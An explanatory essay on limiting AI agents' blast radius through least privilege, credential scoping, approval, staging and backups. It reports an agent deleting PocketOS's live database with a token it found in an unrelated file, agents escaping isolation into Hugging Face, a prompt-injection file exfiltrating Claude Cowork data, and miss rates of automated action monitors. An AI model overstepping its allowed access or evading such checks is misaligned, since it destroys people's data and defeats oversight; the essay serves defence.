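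The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Hardy's solution was the capability, a credential that identifies one object and permits its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would have had none to give for the billing file. Researchers can get something similar from a signed S3 upload link, which lets its holder upload one named file until the link expires.

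Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, argue that language-model agents are confused deputies by construction, because the agents act on natural-language instructions and an attacker may have written some of the text they read.

In 2026, both Jarmak and Anthropic's engineers applied the older ideas to agents. Jarmak writes that "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius" (the damage an agent can do), because a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions. Anthropic's engineers describe their problem as how to cap the blast radius. They say the company did not release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great.

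### How one request deleted PocketOS's data

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its systems ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system.

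1. The agent found a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, assuming that this would affect only staging. The volume held the live database.
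4. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the backups stored in the volume disappeared with it. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

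Railway did recover the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps its own off-site copies for disasters, whether or not customers set up backups. PocketOS therefore had about three days of disruption rather than a permanent three-month gap, but Crane could not have counted on that when the token was created.

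Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window did not cover API deletions. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the API and the backups.

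### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and its instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, as it was with Replit's agent. But Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, so the agent clearly overreached. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

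Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane says that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it allowed everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project, or environment, such as staging. Crane's token had account scope, the widest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

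Both seem partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but apart from permissions for third-party apps, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. If Crane had chosen a token restricted to the live environment to manage the live services' domains, it might still have been able to delete the live database. A token restricted to staging would have protected that database but couldn't have managed the live domains.

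PocketOS also made mistakes by leaving an account-wide token in a file its agent could read and having no recent backup outside the volume. Railway did document that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though a small company could easily miss that. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, whose company sells access-management software, calls the incident an access control failure.

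I think that is the most useful view, although the person who offered it has a product to sell. A better-behaved agent would have left the database alone, but no supplier can guarantee that an agent will behave well. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the loss however the agent behaved. A delay on API deletions or a recent independent backup would have greatly reduced the loss.

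### Finding everything a credential can reach

Saltzer and Schroeder show why a list of current permissions is not enough to determine whether a user could ever open a certain file. One must also check whether the user may change who can open the file, whether the user may change who can make that change, and so on.

A group can do the same for an agent's credential:

1. List everything the credential permits.
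2. Add every other identity or secret that those permissions let the agent obtain or run as. These include passwords in files it can read, accounts it can switch to, and services that run its code with their own permissions.
3. List what each addition permits, and repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.
4. Find the most costly thing the agent could do with everything on the list.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls the result the agent's effective authority. If the group has 30 identities and secrets in total, the method needs at most 30 rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one. In a small laboratory it will usually take two or three.

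For PocketOS, the starting list should have included every credential in every file the agent could read, even though Crane had not meant the agent to use them. One was the account-wide Railway token, which could delete any volume in the account. The first round would have added the settings of the hosted services, which commonly contain database passwords and keys to other companies' services. PocketOS billed customers through Stripe. If its settings included a Stripe key, the second round would have added whatever that key allowed, perhaps refunds.

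Crane could have stopped at the starting list, because losing the live database and its backups was already unacceptable. But Crane believed the token could only manage domains. A token's original purpose is a poor guide to its permissions, so the list has to come from the provider's documentation or, better, a test.

Jarmak recommends testing that the agent's ordinary identity fails when it tries a forbidden write. An identity with extra permission should succeed at the intended action but still fail at related destructive ones. In a few minutes, Crane could have created an empty volume and tried to delete it with the domain token. Jarmak advises repeating the tests whenever a role, scope or tool changes, since a provider can widen a permission without the group noticing.

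### When the list is incomplete

If a credential can create other credentials, the group's list of what it could damage should include everything the new credentials could do. An agent might create a token with wider access or a later expiry date, and cancelling the original token may leave the new one working.

Policies that protect a storage bucket or a code branch don't reliably limit an agent that has permission to change them. According to the AI-assisted blog post *How to prevent data loss on GitHub when working with agents* (2026), the default token for GitHub's command-line tool can switch off the rules that protect a branch. A group whose agent has that token should not rely on branch protection to limit the agent.

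The agent may also act through a system that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's Claude Cowork blocked network traffic except to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that API. Claude then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through the approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there. It fixed the flaw by rejecting any request that lacked the session's own token.

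Even large companies can misjudge what their agents can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why no program can check every system

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *Protection in operating systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might use, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a user who owns a file give someone else the right to read it, and others can add rows and columns.

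Harrison and colleagues proved that it is undecidable in general whether any sequence of commands could ever put a certain right in a cell of the access matrix where it does not belong. No program can give the correct answer for every possible system and always finish.

The proof works because the commands can imitate any computer program. The cells of the table represent the program's memory, and each command carries out one step. The designer arranges the commands so that the forbidden right appears only if the imitated program stops. A method that could always predict whether the right would appear could therefore predict whether any given program will stop. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

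This result depends on commands being able to keep adding rows and columns. If commands can only change the rights in an existing table, the number of possible tables is finite, so a program could in principle check them all. Similarly, the practical method above is guaranteed to finish because it works through a fixed list of identities and secrets. It loses that guarantee if a credential can create more identities.

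Systems with simpler rules can be easy to check even if they allow new identities. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer-security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in the same year. In their take-grant model, rights are arrows between users, programs and files. An agent with the "take" right over a helper account can acquire any right the helper has, and an agent with the "grant" right can pass its own rights to the helper. A program can follow these arrows to check whether a right could spread to the wrong place, in time proportional to the size of the system.

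The 1976 proof rules out a tool that works for every setup. It doesn't prevent a laboratory from checking its own setup, so a group should keep that setup simple enough to check, with a few identities that each have one purpose and no permission for agents to create credentials or edit policies. Hardy describes a more complicated setup at Tymshare, where the full condition for which program could open which file needed 14 "ands" and "ors" by the time the company had patched its rules.

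Saltzer and Schroeder recommend simple mechanisms because ordinary use won't reveal an unwanted access path. Nobody had tried to delete a PocketOS volume with the domain token before the agent did. If a group can't tell whether a permission allows something dangerous, it should assume that it does. The group will reject some harmless credentials but is much less likely to accept a harmful one.

### What each kind of limit bounds

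If a group decides that a credential gives too much access, it can restrict the credential in several ways. The last column of this table shows how each restriction would have affected the PocketOS deletion.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open | Effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource scope | Which projects, folders or tables the credential covers | Any permitted action inside them | Saves the data if the token excludes the live volume |
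| Permission boundary | The most that an identity can do, whatever else someone grants it | Anything inside the boundary | Saves the data if the boundary excludes deletion |
| Spending cap | Money | Data | None |
| Rate limit | The number of requests in a given time | One very harmful request | None |
| Separate account | Damage to anything in other accounts | Credentials that work in both accounts | Saves the data if the agent has no key to the live account |
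| Expiry | How long the credential works | Everything the agent does before then | Helps only if the token expires before the agent finds it |

**Resource scope** should usually come first, because it is simple and limits every kind of harm. It works best when the provider also lets the group limit operations. If the provider doesn't, Jarmak suggests putting a small service between the agent and the provider. For PocketOS, such a service could have held the Railway token and accepted only requests to add or remove a domain. The service would have had to run under an account whose files the agent could not read.

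A permission boundary helps limit the damage from credentials that can create others. In Amazon's cloud, an identity with a boundary can do only what both its own permissions and the boundary allow. An administrator can let an agent create identities for its jobs on condition that each one has the same boundary, but the agent must not have permission to remove or edit that boundary.

A spending cap suits an agent that rents computers, but it doesn't protect the data the agent handles. A rate limit works when harm builds up through many small actions. If an agent can change at most 10 records an hour and someone checks the changes every 24 hours, at most 240 records will need correcting after each check. At half an hour per record, that is 120 hours of work. No practical rate limit would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, because deleting a volume takes only one request.

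A separate account gives the clearest boundary, because the group can easily see what the agent can't reach. The agent might have full control of an account that holds working copies, plus a read-only credential for the originals. Permission to delete backups should belong to a third account that the agent can't use. Jarmak points out that the agent can still check when the last backup ran by using a read-only status page.

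**Expiry** can greatly reduce the chance of a loss, but not its possible size. It helps with forgotten and stolen tokens. If Crane needed to manage domains for an hour a month, one-hour tokens would have worked for 12 hours a year instead of all 8,760, and the agent would very probably have found an expired token. But an agent with a valid one-hour token could still carry out 400 nine-second deletions, one after another, before it expired.

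*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to outside services through MCP, a common standard. The analysis found that 53% relied on long-lived credentials (fixed keys or personal tokens), while only 8.5% used OAuth, which gives an application limited access to an account.

Ganesan proposes a stricter design in which a separate program would keep the agent's keys in secure hardware. A person would sign a "mandate" listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission ends. An agent could pass on part of its mandate to another agent but never add to it. Nobody has fully built the system yet, and even a working version would not stop an agent from misusing the access its mandate allows. Claude Cowork already uses a simpler design, which leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password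 store and gives the virtual machine a narrower token for each session. That token can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials.

It may also help to hide dangerous tools until an agent needs them. Iyer and Babu tested a system that reveals a tool only when the task requires it and a trusted step, such as user confirmation, has authorised it. Planted instructions could no longer trigger the hidden high-risk tools, but the protection failed when the researchers let the attacker forge the authorisation.

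Hiding tools does little if the agent also has a shell and can find a token. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with `curl`, an ordinary command for sending web requests, and did not need a Railway tool. The fixed set of tools in Railway's MCP server can make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, as Abdelwahab claims, only if the agent has no other route to Railway.

### Whether the principle blocks useful work

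An agent that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a common type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. A read-only token for that repository would be much safer. But the next task may be to repair code, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A researcher who has to create a new token for every task will probably soon create one broad token and keep it.

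Permissions can be too narrow for an agent to do its job well. Jarmak cites an account from one organisation where agents with too little access made decisions based on an incomplete view of the system.

The principle is less restrictive than it may seem, because it limits the worst loss rather than the number of permissions. An agent can have complete control of a disposable copy of a database. If the data isn't confidential, it can often have wide read access, with write access to only one part. A group could prepare four or five credentials for its usual jobs so that nobody has to design one mid-task.

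Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" permissions, which would be more flexible. The agent would start with very few permissions and borrow others for a limited time, drawing on a budget that slowly refills. More powerful permissions would use more of the budget, and certain combinations would be forbidden no matter how much was left. The agent would see how much each permission uses and could choose a way to do the task that uses less. The idea is promising, but the researchers say that how well it works in practice is still an open question.

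Anthropic's own practice might look like evidence against the principle. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Anthropic now calls that level of access routine and says the access makes its developers more productive.

An outage can still be an acceptable loss. If 200 people depend on a service and engineers can restart it within two hours, they lose at most 400 hours of work in total. The same access would be much harder to justify if the agent could also erase the only copy of the service's data. A laboratory with one part-time administrator should expect a longer outage than Anthropic would have. The company's example supports giving agents a lot of access where someone has limited the damage they can do, as its engineers recommend.

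### Whether agents need stricter limits than people

Researchers and administrators already hold credentials that would let them destroy years of work, and most never do, so it may seem inconsistent to deny an agent a token that a doctoral student keeps on a laptop.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a case that seems to support this objection. Three developers ran coding agents with approval switched off, on computers that held credentials for live databases. During debugging, two of the agents sent commands to delete whole tables from live systems. Both were temporary tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild. The deletions were authorised and nobody lost any data.

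But no control in that setup could distinguish a temporary table from an important one before an agent deleted it, so the good outcome depended entirely on the agents choosing the right tables. The same would be true if a developer typed the command, and Saltzer and Schroeder intended least privilege for people as well as programs. Kyoto University lost 77 TB of files without any AI involved.

There are still good reasons to be stricter with agents than with people. Agents make far more writes, and they may follow instructions hidden in a file. They may also use a colleague's token they find in an unrelated folder, which a person would usually know not to do. An administrator can keep a powerful emergency credential out of agents' reach by storing it on a device where none run, and gives up very little by doing so.

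Most credentials have many permissions they don't use, which suggests that a group can greatly reduce an agent's access without interfering with its work. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Some unused permissions are for rare emergencies, so a group shouldn't remove them all without checking what they are for.

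### What to do when a limit might fail

Any limit on a credential can fail. The provider's software may have a flaw, an administrator may attach the wrong policy, or the list of systems it can reach may be incomplete. Someone could object that estimating the worst case is meaningless if the actual damage could always be a little greater.

A limit on what a credential can damage can greatly reduce the average loss even if it sometimes fails. In an invented example, a harmful write would cause a loss of 4,000 hours without any limit. A narrow credential caps the loss at 40 hours, but the cap fails 1% of the time. The average loss per harmful write is then 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 4,000, or about 80 hours, which is one-fiftieth of the loss without the cap.

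Half of those 80 hours come from the rare occasions when the cap fails. Narrowing the credential further would therefore achieve less than adding an independent protection, such as a backup in another account. Railway's off-site copies provided that protection for PocketOS after the others had failed. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, they advise reviewing it carefully to see whether the problem matters.

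### How small permissions add up

A loss that is acceptable from one agent may be too large when multiplied by thirty. Thirty agents that can each destroy at most 40 hours of work can together destroy 1,200 hours. These losses may well occur in the same week, since agents can fail together. A group that can tolerate losing only 400 hours at once should limit each agent to about 13 hours, or keep the 40-hour limit and run only ten agents.

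Adding up the damage each agent could do with its own credentials underestimates the risk if agents can combine their permissions. Suppose one agent can edit an analysis script but can't access the data, while a second can delete data but only runs the approved script. Each looks safe when reviewed separately, but the first can add a deletion command to the script, and the second will run it.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes finding such combinations by drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads. If two agents can send each other messages, the arrows go both ways, since a reply can carry hidden instructions just as a request can. The damage an agent could do then includes whatever damage could be done by the agents its arrows lead to. The arrows show which combinations deserve attention, but they are not evidence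 that one agent will control another.

In many laboratories nearly every agent reads from and writes to a shared folder, so every agent would have an arrow to every other. To avoid this, Parisel keeps only arrows whose possible impact exceeds a threshold the organisation chooses. A simpler option for a research group is to apply the reach method to all connected agents as if they were one. If the combined worst case is unacceptable, the group can break a connection, for example by making the approved script read-only for every agent.

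## Approval before a change and undo after it

Even an agent with a narrow credential can make harmful changes within its limits. A group can reduce the loss by stopping a harmful write before it happens, which lowers p in the formula for expected loss, or by reversing it afterwards, which raises r. Approval has to work at every risky step, while a recovery copy has to work only after something has gone wrong, though some losses can't be recovered.

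### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code originally let the agent read freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic says that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they gave each one. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

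A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who always clicks "yes" approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which boredom cannot affect, approves about 99% of the requests it sees.

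Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts for commands. Part of the gap is probably taste, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. But the gap also suggests that people will say no when a request is easy to understand.

Anthropic's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents. Fewer prompts could improve review if people read the remaining ones more carefully, and fewer people might switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether.

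### How many dangerous commands reviewers catch

Measuring how well people review permission requests requires planting dangerous ones and counting the refusals. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

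Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It has a separate AI model judge the agent's riskier actions and block those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request.

The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a distracted person to the automatic check would have made almost no difference. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 between them, or 89.6%.

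These testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a researcher whose data is in the folder might check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different people or tasks may explain part of that difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

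Anthropic's earlier figure, that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, rests on much less evidence. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions from employees' sessions, of which auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

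In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history.

Auto mode does much worse when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 instructions in which the goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. One reason was that it didn't check edits to files inside the project, which the agent could often use to get the same effect as a command. But it also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since that test in April 2026. Still, researchers can easily make requests that are just as vague, such as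 "tidy up the old runs".

OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that would leave the Codex sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, but Trębacz and colleagues point out that it never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox.

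In the invented example of the unversioned shared store, the agent's expected loss was 80 hours a month. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful writes would reduce that to 69 hours, and one who catches 89% would reduce it to about 9. Keeping old versions without any review reduced it to 4 hours. Combining the better reviewer with old versions would reduce it to less than half an hour, provided they don't fail on the same writes.

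### Showing the effect instead of the command

A permission prompt usually shows a command, and a person can misjudge a command's effect as easily as a filter can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`. What this command does depends on a project file called the Makefile, so it deletes only old build files in one project but the source code and Git history in another.

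Long commands are also hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a multi-part command with error handling and checks. It also offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, the part that makes the edit. Accepting would have let Codex use `sed -i` to edit any file without asking.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs a command before asking for approval. It saves the state of an isolated container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed and what the command tried to contact. An AI reviewer then reads a short report of these effects. The changes stay if the reviewer approves them; otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

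Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a counterpart that was identical except that the tool was harmless.

| What the AI reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
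| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could be strict only by also blocking harmless work, and people tend to switch off a check that blocks most of what they do. When Wu and colleagues removed the before-and-after text of changed files from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a change in size.

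The reviewer in these tests was an AI model, so the tests don't measure how well human reviewers would do, though a person can't tell what a hidden script does from its name either. Caper can't reverse anything that leaves the container, and it would pass a tool that delays its damage by a week.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files, designed a file system called YoloFS that postpones the user's decision until the effects are visible. A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and finds files, so an agent's reads and writes pass through it whichever command makes them. Suppose an agent runs a script that draws the figures for a paper but also deletes the raw data:

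1. **Staging.** YoloFS puts the new figures in a separate holding area and marks the raw data as deleted without deleting it. The agent sees a disk with these changes, but the real files stay as they were.
2. **Snapshot.** When the command finishes, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. **Correction.** If the agent sees that the raw data has gone, it can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
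4. **Permission for sensitive files.** If a command tries to open a file in a protected place, such as a login key in the home directory, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. No answer counts as a refusal. This has to happen in advance, because an agent can't unread a secret.
5. **Commit or discard.** At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and applies them to the real files, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

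The user can save an answer as a rule for that file, which avoids a second question about it.

### How well agents correct their own damage

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, without telling it to look for damage. Without YoloFS, it failed to prevent the harm in 10 of the tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the harm in 8. In one of these, a code formatter had deleted two documentation files. Claude returned to the earlier snapshot, read the formatter's script and concluded that it was not a legitimate formatter.

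In the other 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The changes were still in the holding area, so a user could have rejected them. A program stood in for the user, so nobody measured whether real users would. A person might well miss changes that the agent has already described as expected.

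The second test covered 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, which relies on a sandbox, also averaged 0.4. Real research sessions are much longer than these tasks, so the reduction in interruptions could be larger or smaller in practice.

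When Wu and colleagues tried the same kind of self-correction with a different model on their 102 dangerous tasks, 35.3% ended with damage still in the files that a user would have reviewed. Damage remained in 3 of the 66 tasks where the agent reversed a change, and in 33 of the 36 where it reversed nothing. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the agent recognised the problem. Staging protects the real files even when the agent misses the problem, but the user then has to find the damage.

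The final review is also a form of approval, but the user approves one list of effects instead of hundreds of commands. If the list contains 400 files, many people will skim it. Deletions and changes to raw data are worth checking first, since there should be few of either. Once the user commits, the changes reach the real files, and undoing them requires a backup.

### Undoing changes on remote systems

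YoloFS can't hold back a change to a database or cloud service on another machine, so remote systems need their own ways to undo.

The simplest is a deletion delay, in which the service hides the data at once but erases it only after a set time. A delay works only under certain conditions:

- It has to cover every way of deleting. Railway's delay covered its website but not its API when the agent deleted PocketOS's volume.
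- The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or erase the hidden data early.
- It has to last longer than people take to notice. A 48-hour delay that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

A two-week deletion delay would cover most absences and require only some extra storage. It would not protect overwritten values unless the service also keeps old versions.

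Where a service offers no delay, a second action can sometimes counteract the first. Suppose an agent books a microscope, reserves cluster time for the analysis and then fails to order a reagent. It can cancel the cluster reservation and then the microscope booking, working backwards so that no step stays in place after something it depends on is removed.

This method, called a saga, dates from 1987, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt it for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them.

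A compensating action does not undo every effect of the original action. A colleague may have postponed an experiment because the microscope looked busy, and a supplier may charge for a cancelled order. A model can also write a faulty compensating action, so a group should test the important ones in advance. Rewinding the agent's conversation is no substitute for compensation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which a program can always rewind, from the outside world, which it can rewind only in part.

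Other designs treat an agent's whole task as a transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines this as work that takes effect only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the steps or compensates for them. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, handle each effect according to its type:

- **Effects that can wait** stay in a buffer until the task is complete.
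- **Reversible effects** happen immediately, and Atomix compensates for them where possible if the task fails.
- **Irreversible effects** wait until Atomix has confirmed that the task can finish.

In tests with deliberate faults, Atomix kept irreversible actions from taking effect early if it had classified them correctly, but an action wrongly listed as reversible would still run immediately. *Cordon* (2026) uses a similar outbox, which holds outward-facing actions until the system has checked the whole task.

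Most agents cannot yet roll back their changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on long-running agents, and only 27 of them offer any way to do so.

### Effects with no undo

For some effects, r is zero or close to it, and a group can only limit the consequences.

| Effect | What the group can still do |
|---|---|
| Leaked password | Replace it and check whether anyone used it |
| Leaked patient records | Inform the patients, but not retrieve the copies |
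| Sent email | Send a correction |
| Published software release | Withdraw it and publish a fix, which some users will never install |
| Used sample | Collect another, if the source still exists |

Wu and colleagues also ran a broader set of tasks that included leaks. An agent that could inspect and reverse its file changes caused harm in 21.2% of these tasks, about as often as an agent with no safeguard (19.7%). They attribute this to credentials that nobody could take back once the agent had sent them. Their version left out YoloFS's permission step for sensitive files, which is meant to prevent such leaks.

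Human approval is most useful for irreversible calls, and there may be few enough of them for people to review properly. The earlier estimate of 16 a month would mean less than one approval per working day. These calls are hard to recognise among the rest, and a fixed list identifies them more reliably than the agent's judgment. A group could therefore require approval whenever an agent sends a message outside the group, publishes something or uses up a sample.

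### Keeping a recovery copy that works

In October 2026, the Swedish reality series *The Challenge Sverige* lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its premiere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent deleted the season after the production company gave it access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" and not AI, so the agent's role is uncertain.

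TV4 says that the backup failed, but it has not published the details of its investigation, so it is unclear why. A working backup would have saved the season no matter who or what deleted it. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, which will involve hundreds of people and months of work. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

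A backup has to be stored where the agent can't change it, unlike PocketOS's backups or the options developer's Git history. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test even if it relies on credentials that, if compromised, would also destroy the recovery path. Even a backup on a separate, well-protected server is useless if the only copy of its encryption key is in the home directory that the agent deletes.

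It helps if the backup server fetches the data from the researcher's computer. The computer then needs no credential for the server, so the agent can't find one there. As with Dropbox, the server also has to keep earlier versions.

A backup program can report success every night while copying the wrong folder, so the group has to test it by restoring something:

1. Restore a sample of files to an empty folder on a different computer, using no password or key from the agent's machine.
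2. Open the files and rerun one analysis, then compare the result with the published one.
3. Record how long it took, and estimate the time for a full restoration.

In an invented example, a group expects its untested backup to recover 95% of any loss, but there is a 20% chance that the backup doesn't work at all. On average, the group will recover 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, and permanently lose 24% instead of the 5% it planned for.

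### When a wrong value outlives the backups

A backup that passes every test can still expire before anyone notices the problem. Suppose an agent changes a sample's concentration from 1.5 to 15 in March, and the group keeps daily backups for 30 days. When a reviewer questions the value in November, the group can restore the file, but every remaining backup contains 15.

If the time people take to notice an error follows an exponential distribution with an average of m days, they notice a share 1 − e^(−w/m) of errors within a backup window of w days. If people notice deletions after one day on average, a 30-day window covers practically all of them. If they notice wrong values after 180 days on average, a 30-day window covers only 15% of them, and a 365-day window covers 87%. A group that estimates r from the deleted files it has recovered will therefore be far too optimistic about altered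 values.

Approval tends to miss the same writes, because a plausible wrong number also looks fine in a list of changes. The calculation for the shared store multiplied the benefits of review and old versions, so it doesn't hold for these errors.

A group can keep backups for longer without using much space by keeping daily copies for a month, monthly copies for a year and yearly copies after that. With 12 monthly copies, someone can find the month a value changed by restoring at most four of them, halving the range each time.

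Noticing an unwanted change sooner can help even more. Raw data should never change, so a group can calculate a checksum for each file (a short code that depends on its contents) and store the checksums where the agent can't write. Checking the files against them every week would have revealed the altered concentration while 30 days of backups still included the right one.

Processed data changes often, so a changed checksum is little evidence of an error. If the group keeps the raw data and the scripts, it can recalculate a processed value even after the last good backup has expired, but it would only do so if somebody suspected that the value was wrong.
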